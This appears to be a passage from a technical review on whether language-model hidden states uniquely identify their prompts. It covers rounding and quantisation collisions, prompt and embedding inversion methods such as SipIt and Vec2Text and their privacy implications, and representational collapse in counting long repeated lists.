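Llama's minimum distance in the table is 620 times as large at the last layer as at the first. Nikolaou and colleagues take such growth as a sign that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts. But the vectors also get longer. A hidden state is a running sum of the outputs of all the layers so far, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its growth as inevitable in the usual design. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that vector length increased 4.3-fold in GPT-2 Small, 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B over the layers it analysed.

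If every state becomes three times as long, the distances between states also triple. This makes almost no difference to the next layer, which normalises the vectors before using them. Von Strauss therefore divides the distances at each layer by the average length of the states there (the mean norm). In Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the raw margins grow with depth, but the normalised margins stay roughly flat.

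The GPT-2 continuations may also have moved closer together relative to the length of their vectors, even though the raw distance between them increased. Their average minimum distance grew 2.5-fold from the first layer to the last, while *Intrinsic Structure* found that vector length grew 4.3-fold in the same model. This comparison is rough because the two measurements used different prompts and perhaps different ranges of layers.

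Longer vectors probably don't explain all of Llama's 620-fold increase. At the first layer, the last-token state consists largely of the last token's own vector, so two texts that both end in a full stop start very close together. Later layers add more of the context. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced this process in Llama-2-7B, using words that the model splits into several tokens. By the paper's threshold, a difference one token before the last had reached the last position at layer 2, and a difference two tokens before had reached it at layer 5. A small distance in an early layer can therefore mean that most of the difference hasn't reached the last token yet.

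The near collisions that von Strauss counted fit this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an appreciable share of pairs had states within 0.01 of each other in the early layers, but no pairs did by the middle of the network.

Whether to normalise depends on what might disturb the states. Noise of a fixed size does less harm when the raw margin is larger. Rounding to a fixed number of significant digits produces errors that grow with the numbers being rounded, so scaling up all the states does not protect against it.

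Normalised margins also help to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and found that its normalised margin stayed at about 0.2 throughout, with no systematic change from initialisation. In that model at least, unrelated texts were already separated before training.

### Rounding the states

States with a separation margin $m$ stay distinct under any rounding step $\delta$ below $m/\sqrt d$ (see the first section). For Llama-3.1-8B, whose states have $d = 4{,}096$ entries, that limit is $m/64$.

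Von Strauss tested this by rounding hidden states to 8 and 4 bits. The step at each layer depended on $R$, the size of the largest entry in any state at that layer:

$$\delta = \frac{2R}{2^b - 1},$$

where $b$ is the number of bits. At 8 bits the step is $2R/255$, which is guaranteed to be safe if $R$ is less than about twice the margin. At 4 bits the step is $2R/15$, and $R$ has to be less than about an eighth of the margin.

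The 4-bit condition is very hard to meet. Suppose the margin is 0.2 times the mean norm, as in the small GPT-2 model, and the states have 4,096 entries. The typical (root-mean-square) entry is then 1/64 of the norm. The 8-bit guarantee holds if the largest entry in the layer is at most about 25 times the typical one, but the 4-bit guarantee requires it to be at most 1.5 times. With 100,000 prompts, a layer has about 400 million entries, and it would be very surprising if none exceeded the 4-bit limit.

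Von Strauss took texts from IMDB film reviews and C4, cut them to a fixed length, removed duplicates and counted pairs of hidden states that were identical bit for bit. The models ran in bf16, a 16-bit format that the paper treats as full precision. No states collided in bf16 or after rounding to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs out of at most 5 billion, mostly in deep layers.

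Unusually large entries make this kind of rounding much coarser. If the largest entry is 30 and most others are around 1, the 4-bit step is about 4, so every entry smaller than 2 becomes zero. The 8-bit step is about 0.24, which preserves much more. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how early layers in some models produce extreme values in a few entries, which persist through most of the network until late layers cancel them. These values are therefore at most part of the reason for collisions in deep layers. Von Strauss acknowledges that clipping the range, or using a separate scale for each entry, could reduce the distortion.

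According to von Strauss, the 8-bit condition is consistent with the absence of collisions at every layer, while the 4-bit condition fails in the deep layers where collisions appear. This match is weaker support for the formula than it seems, because the guarantee requires the true minimum distance between prompts, while the calculation uses the 1st percentile of the distances from each prompt to its nearest neighbour. About 1% of prompts have a neighbour closer than that. Failing the condition also doesn't imply that collisions will occur. The direct count of collisions is better evidence that 8-bit rounding is harmless on these texts.

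### Rounding the weights

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even with 4-bit numbers, but they had rounded the model's weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs) and not its states. They compared two low-precision formats, FP4 with 4 bits and INT8 with 8 bits, against ordinary 32-bit weights. These are the minimum distances at the last layer:

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 32-bit weights |
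|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.281 | 6.597 | 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.748 | 2.692 | 1.136 |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.368 | 20.956 | 8.780 |

Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, which then computes its states in the usual way. Each 4-bit weight can take only 16 values before scaling, but each entry of a hidden state is a sum of thousands of products of weights and more precise numbers, so it can take far more than 16 values. Rounding the states themselves after this calculation restricts every entry to the same coarse set of values, and any two states whose entries all round to the same values become identical.

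Common software separates the two operations. Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes documentation* explains how to load a model with 4-bit weights and calculate in bf16 or 32-bit format. The 8-bit method in its *Transformers documentation* multiplies most numbers as 8-bit integers and unusually large ones in 16-bit format, then returns 16-bit results.

Rounding weights can cause collisions. In the toy attention layer from the first section, rounding the weights 0.6 and 0.4 to the nearest half makes both 0.5, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) collide again. The proof doesn't rule this out, because rounded parameters don't come from a continuous distribution. The absence of collisions in quantised models is therefore an empirical result, limited by the choice of texts in the same way as the main search. Nikolaou and colleagues extended this result to two larger models with 4-bit weights, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters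 and Llama-3.1-70B, where the minimum last-layer distances were 8.759 and 3.975.

They also say that quantisation more than doubles the minimum distance and so preserves the integrity of the representations. The table supports the doubling for 8-bit weights, but with 4-bit weights the distance rises by a factor of only 1.8 for Llama and 1.5 for Mistral. Larger distances are also not necessarily an improvement. Rounding errors in the weights could make all the states longer, or push the states for similar prompts apart in ways unrelated to their content. Without the norms, we can't tell whether the states became easier to distinguish relative to their size.

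The collisions that von Strauss found occurred in stored copies of the states, which were rounded after the model had finished running. The experiment therefore measures how much precision is needed to tell the states apart, but it doesn't show how a model would behave if it computed with 4-bit states.

### Distance per changed token

Von Strauss also tried to measure how far a state moves for each token that changes. The Hamming distance $d_H$ between two prompts of the same length is the number of positions at which their tokens differ. The co-Lipschitz constant is the smallest ratio of the distance between states to the Hamming distance:

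$$\alpha = \min_{s \neq s'} \frac{\lVert f(s) - f(s') \rVert}{d_H(s, s')}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.1$, changing one token moves the state by at least 0.1, and changing ten tokens moves it by at least 1.

Von Strauss estimated the constant by sampling 50,000 random pairs of texts at each layer and taking the 1st percentile of their ratios. At the last layer, the normalised estimate tended to fall as the prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, especially in the larger models. Von Strauss concludes that models are more "contractive" on long prompts, meaning the same edit moves the state less.

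The division by Hamming distance could produce this fall on its own. Two unrelated texts of $K$ tokens share a token at a given position only by chance, so their Hamming distance is close to $K$. Suppose the states of unrelated texts are one mean norm apart at every length. The normalised ratio then falls 32-fold, from about 1/16 (0.06) at 16 tokens to about 1/512 (0.002) at 512 tokens, even though the states are no closer together. The small GPT-2 model had a normalised estimate of about 0.002, which matches this calculation if its prompts were 512 tokens long.

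Even the exact constant has to fall as prompts get longer, unless the states spread out in proportion to prompt length. If no two states are more than a distance $D$ apart, then $\alpha \leq D/K$, because some pairs of prompts differ at all $K$ positions.

Multiplying the estimates by $K$ would show whether the fall comes entirely from the division. If so, the result will be constant, but if it still falls, the states of unrelated texts are getting closer. The other measurements favour division as the explanation. The normalised margins, which are not divided by length, are fairly stable across prompt lengths. Nikolaou and colleagues also found that the minimum, mean and maximum distances in GPT-2 Small rise at short lengths and then level off.

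So the reported fall probably comes mostly from dividing by $K$. Changing one token may still have less effect in a longer prompt, but comparing random pairs of texts can't show whether it does.

### Experiments with small edits

Measuring the effect of one changed token requires pairs of prompts that differ only in that token. Several studies from 2026 make similar measurements, but none reports the smallest distance between last-token states across one-token edits at every position in a long prompt.

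*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares different token sequences that spell the same text. A model normally splits a text into tokens in one standard way, but it can also process other splits, such as "re" and "turn" for "return". Using programming problems as prompts, the study measured how far the last-token state of OLMo-2-7B moved at each layer under alternative splits and, for comparison, under typing errors. The states for different splits of the same text clustered together but still encoded the differences between them, which is consistent with a model that treats the splits as nearly equivalent without merging them.

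The effect of an edit on last-token states depends heavily on its position. *SOL* (2026) compared these states from GPT-2 Large for two groups of 5,000 texts, after replacing tokens at the beginning, middle or end of the texts in one group. It used the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two clouds of points by projecting them onto many random lines. The distance was 0.97 without replacements, 2.55 with replacements at the beginning, 3.75 in the middle and 23.92 at the end. Measured from the baseline, edits at the end had about 14.5 times the effect of edits at the beginning. These are distances between groups, so they don't show how far apart individual pairs of states are. But they suggest that the exhaustive search over final tokens tested the kind of edit that moves the last-token state most.

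The co-Lipschitz constant counts every substitution as one unit, but the choice of token also matters. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) examined 200 families of short messages whose variants differed by single-token substitutions, such as "works" for "work" or "on" for "in". Within a family, the variants' input vectors were nearly the same distance apart. The correlation between this distance and the difference in the model's next-token predictions was only about 0.2 in both Qwen3 and GPT-2. It may be low partly because the input distances varied so little. Even so, two edits of equal size at the input can have quite different effects on what the model predicts.

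## Recovering the prompt from hidden states

Reconstructing the prompt is a stronger test than the collision searches, which only measured how far apart the states of different prompts are. If an algorithm can recover the exact text from hidden states, then the differences between states survive a computer's rounding, and the algorithm can use them to tell prompts apart. To recover a token, the algorithm has to distinguish it from other tokens that could stand in the same place. It therefore compares prompts that differ in a single token, and a random sample of texts almost never contains such pairs.

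### SipIt with a vocabulary of three tokens

Nikolaou and colleagues built SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt can work from left to right.

Suppose a toy model has only the tokens a, b and c, with values 1, 2 and 4. The state at each position is the token's value plus half the previous state. An unknown prompt produces the states 2, 5 and 3.5.

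| Position | Observed state | Tokens recovered so far | State if the next token is a | State if it is b | State if it is c | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none | 1 | 2 | 4 | b |
| 2 | 5 | b | 2 | 3 | 5 | c |
| 3 | 3.5 | b, c | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | a |

Only b gives the observed state at position 1. SipIt fixes b as the first token, computes the state each possible second token would produce after it, and finds that c matches. It then fixes b and c and finds that a matches at position 3, so the prompt is (b, c, a).

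This takes at most three trials per position, or nine in total, although there are 27 possible prompts of three tokens. In general, SipIt needs at most $T|V|$ trials for a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, whereas the number of possible prompts is $|V|^T$. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the maximum is about a million trials, compared with about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. The running time also depends on how long each trial takes, which increases as the recovered text grows.

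The observed states don't have to be exact. Let $\pi$ be the tokens recovered so far and $h_t(\pi, v)$ the state at position $t$ if the next token is $v$. The smallest gap between candidate states is

$$\Delta_{\pi,t} = \min_{v \neq v'} \lVert h_t(\pi, v) - h_t(\pi, v') \rVert.$$

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still recovers the whole prompt if the error in each observed state is less than half of this gap. In the toy model, a and b always give states that are 1 apart, so the gap is 1 at every position. If the third state is observed as 3.9 instead of 3.5, a is still the closest candidate, but if it is observed as 4.1, b is closer.

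The reasoning is the same as for the separation margin, but the gap covers only the candidates that could follow one particular beginning. It is therefore never smaller than the margin over all prompts, and it can be much larger. SipIt accepts the first candidate whose state is within a chosen tolerance of the observed state. If the tolerance is too small, noise can make SipIt reject the right token. If the tolerance is too large, SipIt may accept a wrong one.

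SipIt's success is evidence that the full set of states identifies the prompt, but not that the last-token state alone does, which is the stronger property in the theorem. SipIt only requires that different next tokens after the same beginning give different states. In the toy model, (b, b, b) and (c, a, b) also end in the state 3.5, so all three prompts collide at the last position. SipIt still recovers each of them because their earlier states differ.

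### SipIt on real models

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. About 90% of the prompts were meaningful sentences, and the rest were random tokens. SipIt recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying the vocabulary in random order also recovered every token, but took 3,890 seconds, about 140 times as long.

The difference comes from the order in which SipIt tries tokens. It starts with a vector that doesn't have to belong to any token and computes the state this vector would produce. It then uses the gradient to move the vector so that this state gets closer to the observed one, and tests the untried token nearest to the vector. An earlier gradient-based method, HardPrompts, recovered none of the prompts, but it is meant to find prompts that work about as well as the original.

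SipIt also recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. It took 112 seconds on average for Mistral and 549 for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. At each position it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary, or roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

Nikolaou and colleagues present this as evidence that SipIt tolerates the noise from quantisation. That would follow if the observed states came from the 4-bit model and the candidate states from the original one. If the same 4-bit model produced both, rounding changed them in the same way and there was no error to tolerate. The result would then show that the 4-bit models produce distinguishable states for different candidate tokens, but would not test the half-gap condition.

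Stopping at the first match also limits what each recovery shows about the rest of the vocabulary. On the two larger models, SipIt left more than 99% of the alternatives untested. The tokens it tried were probably among the hardest to rule out, since the gradient leads towards tokens that nearly reproduce the observed state. The random-order search on GPT-2 is a broader check because it tries about half of the vocabulary on average before reaching the right token.

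### A slower search that sometimes fails

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026) used a similar approach on GPT-2 Small but tested tokens much less often. At each position, the method adjusts a continuous vector until it reproduces the observed last-layer state closely enough or runs out of steps. It checks real tokens only after that, starting with the one nearest to the vector, and accepts the first that reproduces the state. If none does, it accepts the nearest token.

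All the prompts were 10 tokens long, and the success rate depended heavily on the settings:

| Source of text | Maximum steps | Maximum tokens checked | Number of prompts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| C4 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35% |
| C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

The paper attributes the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to checking more tokens, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate experiment with the limit fixed at 2,000 tokens, 2,000 steps gave about 84%. More steps therefore seem to account for roughly half of the improvement, though the experiments used different samples of prompts.

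SipIt recovered all of the first 100 C4 prompts. The slower method recovered 73% of them with the third row's settings and 96% with the fourth's, and was at least 27 times slower per token. Both methods read the same states, so the slower method's failures were not collisions, and the states contained the information it failed to recover.

The method can detect when it has accepted a wrong token, because the right token reproduces the observed hidden state almost perfectly and a wrong one leaves an obvious mismatch. This mismatch grows because every later prediction starts from the wrong text. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error of failed recoveries was about ten orders of magnitude larger than that of successful ones. The right and wrong tokens therefore gave clearly different hidden states, and the failures occurred because the search stopped near the wrong token.

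Most of the wrongly recovered tokens were common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The paper attributes this to the input vectors of common words lying close together, so that a small remaining error in the continuous vector can make the wrong word the nearest one. It also says that names, numbers and technical terms are easier to recover, which would be bad for privacy. But the main evidence is a count of failures, and common words would appear often in that count even if their failure rate were no higher than that of other words. Similarly, 417 of the 542 failures involved tokens that begin with a space, but most tokens in ordinary English text do. Failure rates for each type of token would be a better test.

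### Recovering text from the last-token state alone

Neither of these methods works with only the last-token state. Without the states at earlier positions, an algorithm can't confirm the first token before moving on to the second, so it has to consider whole prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues say exact recovery from the last-token state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

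Badger defines invertibility as having a feasible inverse, and judges a model's memory of its input by how accurately someone can reconstruct the input with a fixed amount of computation. Badger also gives a reason to expect this memory to be poor. Predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier tokens, so training puts little pressure on a model to store the whole text in one vector.

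To measure memory, Badger froze a model and trained a second network, the decoder, to reproduce the input from the last-token state of the final layer. These are the percentages of tokens that the decoders placed correctly, for web text of different lengths:

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
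| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

The values for 512 tokens are close to what a decoder recovers from an untrained model. Badger's decoder recovered 5.0% of tokens from a small transformer trained on next-token prediction and 4.7% from the same transformer before training. By the theorem, even the untrained transformer's state almost surely contains all the Shannon information about a 512-token prompt, but a trained decoder could recover almost none of it.

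Badger also trained transformers as autoencoders, in which an encoder and a decoder learn together to reproduce the input from a single vector. These autoencoders recovered 95% of tokens from 256-token texts and 43% from 512-token texts. So the size of the vector doesn't explain why the decoders recovered only about 6% of 256-token texts from the language models.

These figures are lower bounds on what a better decoder could recover. When Badger froze a trained autoencoder's encoder and trained a new decoder for it, accuracy fell from 92% to 77% in one architecture and from 43% to 34% in the transformer, although the encoder's vectors were unchanged. The drop could be larger for a language model, which is never trained to produce states that a decoder can use. Accuracy also depends on the text. The decoder for BERT recovered 72% of tokens from 16-token inputs on mathematical web pages, compared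 with 40% on general web text, presumably because mathematical text is less varied.

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) got better results by using a pretrained language model as the decoder. It trained a small network to translate a last-token state into input vectors for this second model, which then wrote out the text. For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, it recovered roughly half of the words. Scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the models, on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores word order. These results are hard to compare directly with Badger's, whose measure requires each token to be in its exact place, so one missing word near the start can make everything after it count as wrong.

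In both studies, recovery is worse for longer prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues' score fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64. The general topic was recovered better than the wording. For example, a text about submissions to the 37th Academy Awards that mentioned 18 films was recovered as a text about the 80th Academy Awards and 14 films.

A fluent decoder might produce plausible text whatever state it receives. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues also trained the system on states paired with unrelated texts, and its scores fell sharply. The recovered words therefore came largely from the state, though the decoder may have filled in some from general patterns of English.

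### Trained inverters for sentence embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into one vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Search systems store these vectors in large databases. Embedding models differ from the decoder-only language models in the theorem, but recovering a text from its embedding is difficult for the same reason as recovering it from a last-token state, because one vector must represent the entire text.

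In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained one network to guess a text from its embedding and a second to improve the guess by comparing its embedding with the original text's embedding. They tested this method, Vec2Text, on 32-token passages from Wikipedia, using the embedding model GTR. The first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 41% of the passages exactly, and keeping several guesses at each round raised this to 92%.

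From the embeddings of one OpenAI model, Vec2Text exactly recovered 61% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8% of texts of about 81 tokens. At both lengths, the embeddings of its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to those of the original texts.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments with the published inverters in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. They recovered 94% of the 32-token passages from GTR embeddings. For the OpenAI model, they had only the inverter trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, which recovered just 4.8% of the 32-token texts. Morris and colleagues had reported 61% with an inverter trained for 32-token texts. The embedding model was the same, so testing only the 128-token inverter would have badly underestimated what the embeddings contained. The same inverter also recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones,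 so these embeddings retain some exact spelling as well as meaning.

Seputis and colleagues rounded GTR embeddings to 8 bits. On one collection of texts, the quality of search results did not change, but the BLEU score of the recovered text, which measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 59 to 19. Rounding may not have removed the exact wording, because the inverter was trained on unrounded embeddings and may simply have worked poorly on rounded ones.

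Results with added noise make this explanation plausible. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) added random noise to GTR embeddings and tested several inverters. An ordinary inverter scored 63 on clean embeddings and 13 on noisy ones. Training it on noisy embeddings raised its score on them only to 19, but an inverter that first estimated and removed the noise reached 49. The noise destroyed some information about wording, but much less than the ordinary inverter's low score suggested.

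Wang and colleagues also tested a method from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), which doesn't require training an inverter for each embedding model and recovers meaning better than exact wording. On noisy embeddings from another model, GTE, the embeddings of its reconstructed texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to those of the originals, but its BLEU score was only about 1. The noise-removing inverter had a lower similarity, 0.86, but a BLEU score of 32. A text's embedding can therefore be very close to the target even when the text shares almost none of the original wording.

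The newest results are lower than those from 2023. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text for two commercial models and GTR, and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered the exact text, apart from capitalisation, of 47% of health-related instructions, 25% of general instructions, 14% of Wikipedia passages and 10% of code snippets.

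This doesn't show that newer embeddings are safer. Even for GTR, Elaasar and Lopes recovered only 9% of Wikipedia passages, while Morris and colleagues reported 92%. Elaasar and Lopes used at most five rounds of correction, kept one guess at a time, and trained on web passages instead of Wikipedia. Health questions may also have been easier because many follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of". Without a control that gave the inverter the wrong embeddings, it is hard to tell how much of each recovery came from the embedding and how much from the inverter's familiarity with common phrases.

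Vec2Text does worse on last-token states than on embeddings. Zhao and colleagues trained it on last-token states from Mistral-7B and got a word-overlap score of 0.38 for texts of up to 32 tokens, and 50 rounds of correction did not improve it. Embeddings may be easier to read because embedding models are trained to represent the whole text in one vector. But Zhao and colleagues also trained with far fewer texts than the 5 million passages that Morris and colleagues used, which could explain some of the difference.

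### Reading by an outsider and use by the model

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that because prompts can be recovered from hidden states, a system that stores or transmits those states is in effect handling its users' exact words, which has implications for privacy. This is right if someone could obtain the states at every position along with the model's weights. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that every attack it reviews for recovering text from embeddings needs either access to the embedding model or examples of texts with their embeddings.

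To identify a token, SipIt runs the model again for each candidate and compares the resulting hidden state with the observed one. The model's later layers can't make this comparison, because they receive each state once and have no candidate states to compare it with. A difference in the fifth decimal place could therefore be enough for SipIt to identify a token, even if it had almost no effect on the model's next output.

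The final layer is the clearest example of states that contain recoverable information the model doesn't use. In a decoder-only model, the final layer's states don't feed into any later layer, and the model predicts the token after the prompt only from the state at the last position. The July 2026 experiments recovered prompts from the final-layer states at all ten positions. Anyone with the weights can recover the first nine tokens from the first nine of those states, but the model uses none of the nine to predict the token after the prompt.

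## Long repetitive prompts and limited numerical precision

The collision searches found no identical states, but they mostly compared ordinary texts. Long runs of a single token are a harder test. A rotary model given only copies of one token has the same last-token state however many copies there are, as explained in the section on the proof. A start token breaks this symmetry, but its influence fades as the run gets longer. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, adding one more copy of the last token changes the last-token state by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the prompt grows. They call this representational collapse.

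### Counting copies with one attention head

Suppose an attention head reads a start token with value 0, followed by $n$ copies of a token with value 1, and gives them all equal weight. Its output is the average, $n/(n+1)$. One more copy raises the output by

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} - \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

This gap is never zero, but it shrinks roughly with the square of the length. The format bf16 has room only for multiples of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1, so small gaps can disappear:

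| Copies | Exact output | Stored in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9091 | 233/256 |
| 11 | 0.9167 | 235/256 |
| 50 | 0.9804 | 251/256 |
| 51 | 0.9808 | 251/256 |

The first neighbouring counts to share a stored value are 18 and 19, and above 511 copies the stored value is always 1. In this range, 32-bit numbers are spaced 65,536 times more finely than bf16 numbers, but they can handle only about 256 times as many copies before the gap between the values for neighbouring counts falls below the spacing. This happens at about 15 copies in bf16 and about 4,100 in 32-bit.

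Whether bf16 can separate two counts also depends on how the head encodes them. If the start token has value 1 and the copies have value 0, the output is $1/(n+1)$. The exact gaps are the same as before, but bf16 numbers are much denser near zero, so the format now separates every pair of neighbouring counts up to at least 150, including 50 and 51.

Attention has trouble counting because it computes averages, which preserve proportions but not totals. Barbero and colleagues show that a transformer without positional information or a causal mask produces exactly the same states for the ones and zeros in "10" as in "1100". The toy head's output depends on the count only because the copies are averaged with exactly one start token.

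### The collapse theorem

The theorem covers more than runs of one token. Take any growing sequence of tokens, and let one prompt end in a token $a$ and the other in $a, a$. If $v_n$ and $v^*_{n+1}$ are their last-token states at the final layer, then for any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\lVert v_n - v^*_{n+1} \rVert_1 < \epsilon$$

once the prompts are long enough. The proof has four steps.

1. The prompts agree on their first $n$ tokens, so their states at those positions are identical at every layer. This leaves only the extra position to compare with the one before it.
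2. Both of these positions hold the token $a$, so they start with the same vector.
3. The attention scores are bounded, so no single token can keep a fixed share of the attention as the number of tokens grows. The share that goes to the extra copy tends to zero, and the other weights barely change.
4. The attention outputs at the two positions therefore approach each other. The rest of the layer turns nearby vectors into nearby vectors, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

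Step 2 would fail if the prompts ended in different tokens. Each layer adds its results to its input vectors, so different starting vectors could keep the states apart at any prompt length.

The theorem doesn't establish how long prompts have to be before collapse occurs. If one token's attention score exceeds all the others by 10, it still gets half the attention among about 22,000 others, because $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. A model with sharply focused heads could therefore avoid collapse over long prompts.

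Step 3 also depends on softmax, which gives every token a nonzero attention weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) constructs a counterexample with α-entmax, an alternative that can set weights to exactly zero. In that example, the two states stay at least a fixed distance apart however long the prompts become.

The proof's most questionable assumption is that positional information fades with distance. This assumption is needed because adding a token at the end moves every earlier token one place further away. Barbero and colleagues illustrate the need with two sets of scores, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The resulting attention weights differ by a total of about 0.92 at any length, on a scale from 0 to 2. They acknowledge that rotary embeddings don't always fade in the required way and leave an exact treatment to future work. In simulations with random vectors,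 they saw similar convergence with rotary embeddings, two other positional schemes and no positional encoding.

This assumption matters less for a run of identical tokens, at least in the first layer. All the copies have the same value there, so moving attention from one copy to another doesn't change the average. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) analyses convergence in rotary models directly, for prompts that repeat a block of text many times between a question and a fixed ending.

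*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) reaches the stronger conclusion that, as the input grows, the last-token state comes to depend on the last token alone. It also makes stronger assumptions, namely that the model has one attention head per layer and that the input's statistical pattern stays the same throughout. Two long inputs with the same statistics and the same last token would then have nearly the same last-token state, even if all their other tokens differed. Most real prompts don't have such a uniform pattern. For example, a question after a document is usually quite unlike the document.

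### Repeated digits in Gemma and Gemini

Barbero and colleagues looked for collapse in Google's open model Gemma 7B. They asked it to count the 1s in a string of 1s, then added another 1 and compared the last-layer states for the two strings. At about 50 digits, the difference was already close to machine precision, the size of a rounding error. The difference also shrank with longer strings when random digits came before the final 1s, but more slowly.

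States also converged when the researchers asked the model to copy a string of ones, but inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. They recommend adding such tokens as a simple fix. The commas help because an extra digit changes the number of ones after the last comma, which is within a few tokens of the end. But two strings that differ by a whole group of three digits and a comma still end the same way, so the model may have trouble counting groups instead of digits.

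They also tested Gemini 1.5 on similar tasks. Given a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to misidentify the last digit as a one at around 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and it was asked for the first digit. In the counting tasks, errors grew quickly with length, and the model often answered "100" whatever the true count was. Asking it to work step by step didn't solve the problem.

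The theorem doesn't explain the last-digit errors, because a string ending in zero and a string ending in one have different last tokens. Barbero and colleagues attribute the errors to a related effect, over-squashing. They also report that accuracy improved considerably when they added a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1. The hint didn't reveal the digit, so the model must have failed without it because it didn't use information that was still available from the prompt. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) reports another effect of this kind, in which how much repetition harms retrieval depends on where the model has to answer relative to the repeated block.

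### Counting and copying in newer models

These results are from 2024, but models from 2026 still miscount long lists. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the letters in lists such as "a, a, a". They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Gemini 3.7 Flash 352 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 95. The median rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew from 128,000 tokens to a million.

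Newer models also didn't always have higher capacity. Claude Opus 4 had a capacity of about 600, but the later Claude Opus 5 had one below 200. Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, didn't change the median capacity across 77 models, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that writing out steps helps little here because identical items have nothing to distinguish the last one counted from the rest.

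Copying was better than in the 2024 results but still had a limit. Dai and Fan told two models to copy a list exactly into a tool call. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded with up to 420 items but left out blocks of 50 to 200 items on longer lists. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded with up to 448 items, about five times its counting capacity, but added items that were not in the original on longer lists.

Representational collapse would be a natural explanation for these failures, but several findings count against it as the main one:

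- The lists already had a comma after every item, so separators don't remove the limit.
- In six open models, counting a target letter among other letters was harder than counting identical letters, so long runs of one token are not the cause.
- Collapse should make a model confuse neighbouring counts first, while it can still judge the approximate total. Small errors were common, but most of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors past its limit were exactly 100 too low. When asked for only the last digit of the count, it was right in 233 of 240 trials, at lengths up to 479. It reasoned before answering, however, so this result doesn't test a single hidden state.

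Dai and Fan also trained linear probes to read the count from the last-token state in the six open models. Once the count exceeded a model's capacity, no probe could read it exactly. The estimate from an early layer still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell. The models therefore still contained some information about the count after their answers had become wrong.

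At shorter lengths, the evidence against collapse is clearer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) studied five small models. Three failed to count ten copies of "apple", including Llama-3.2-1B, which answered 8. A linear probe could predict the number of copies, from 3 to 15, almost perfectly from Llama's last-token state at every layer after the input. The probe may have used the length of the prompt instead of a count, but either way the states for neighbouring counts were easy to tell apart. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to one of the small networks late in the model. Removing that network's output changed some answers but never corrected them, so it was only part of the cause.

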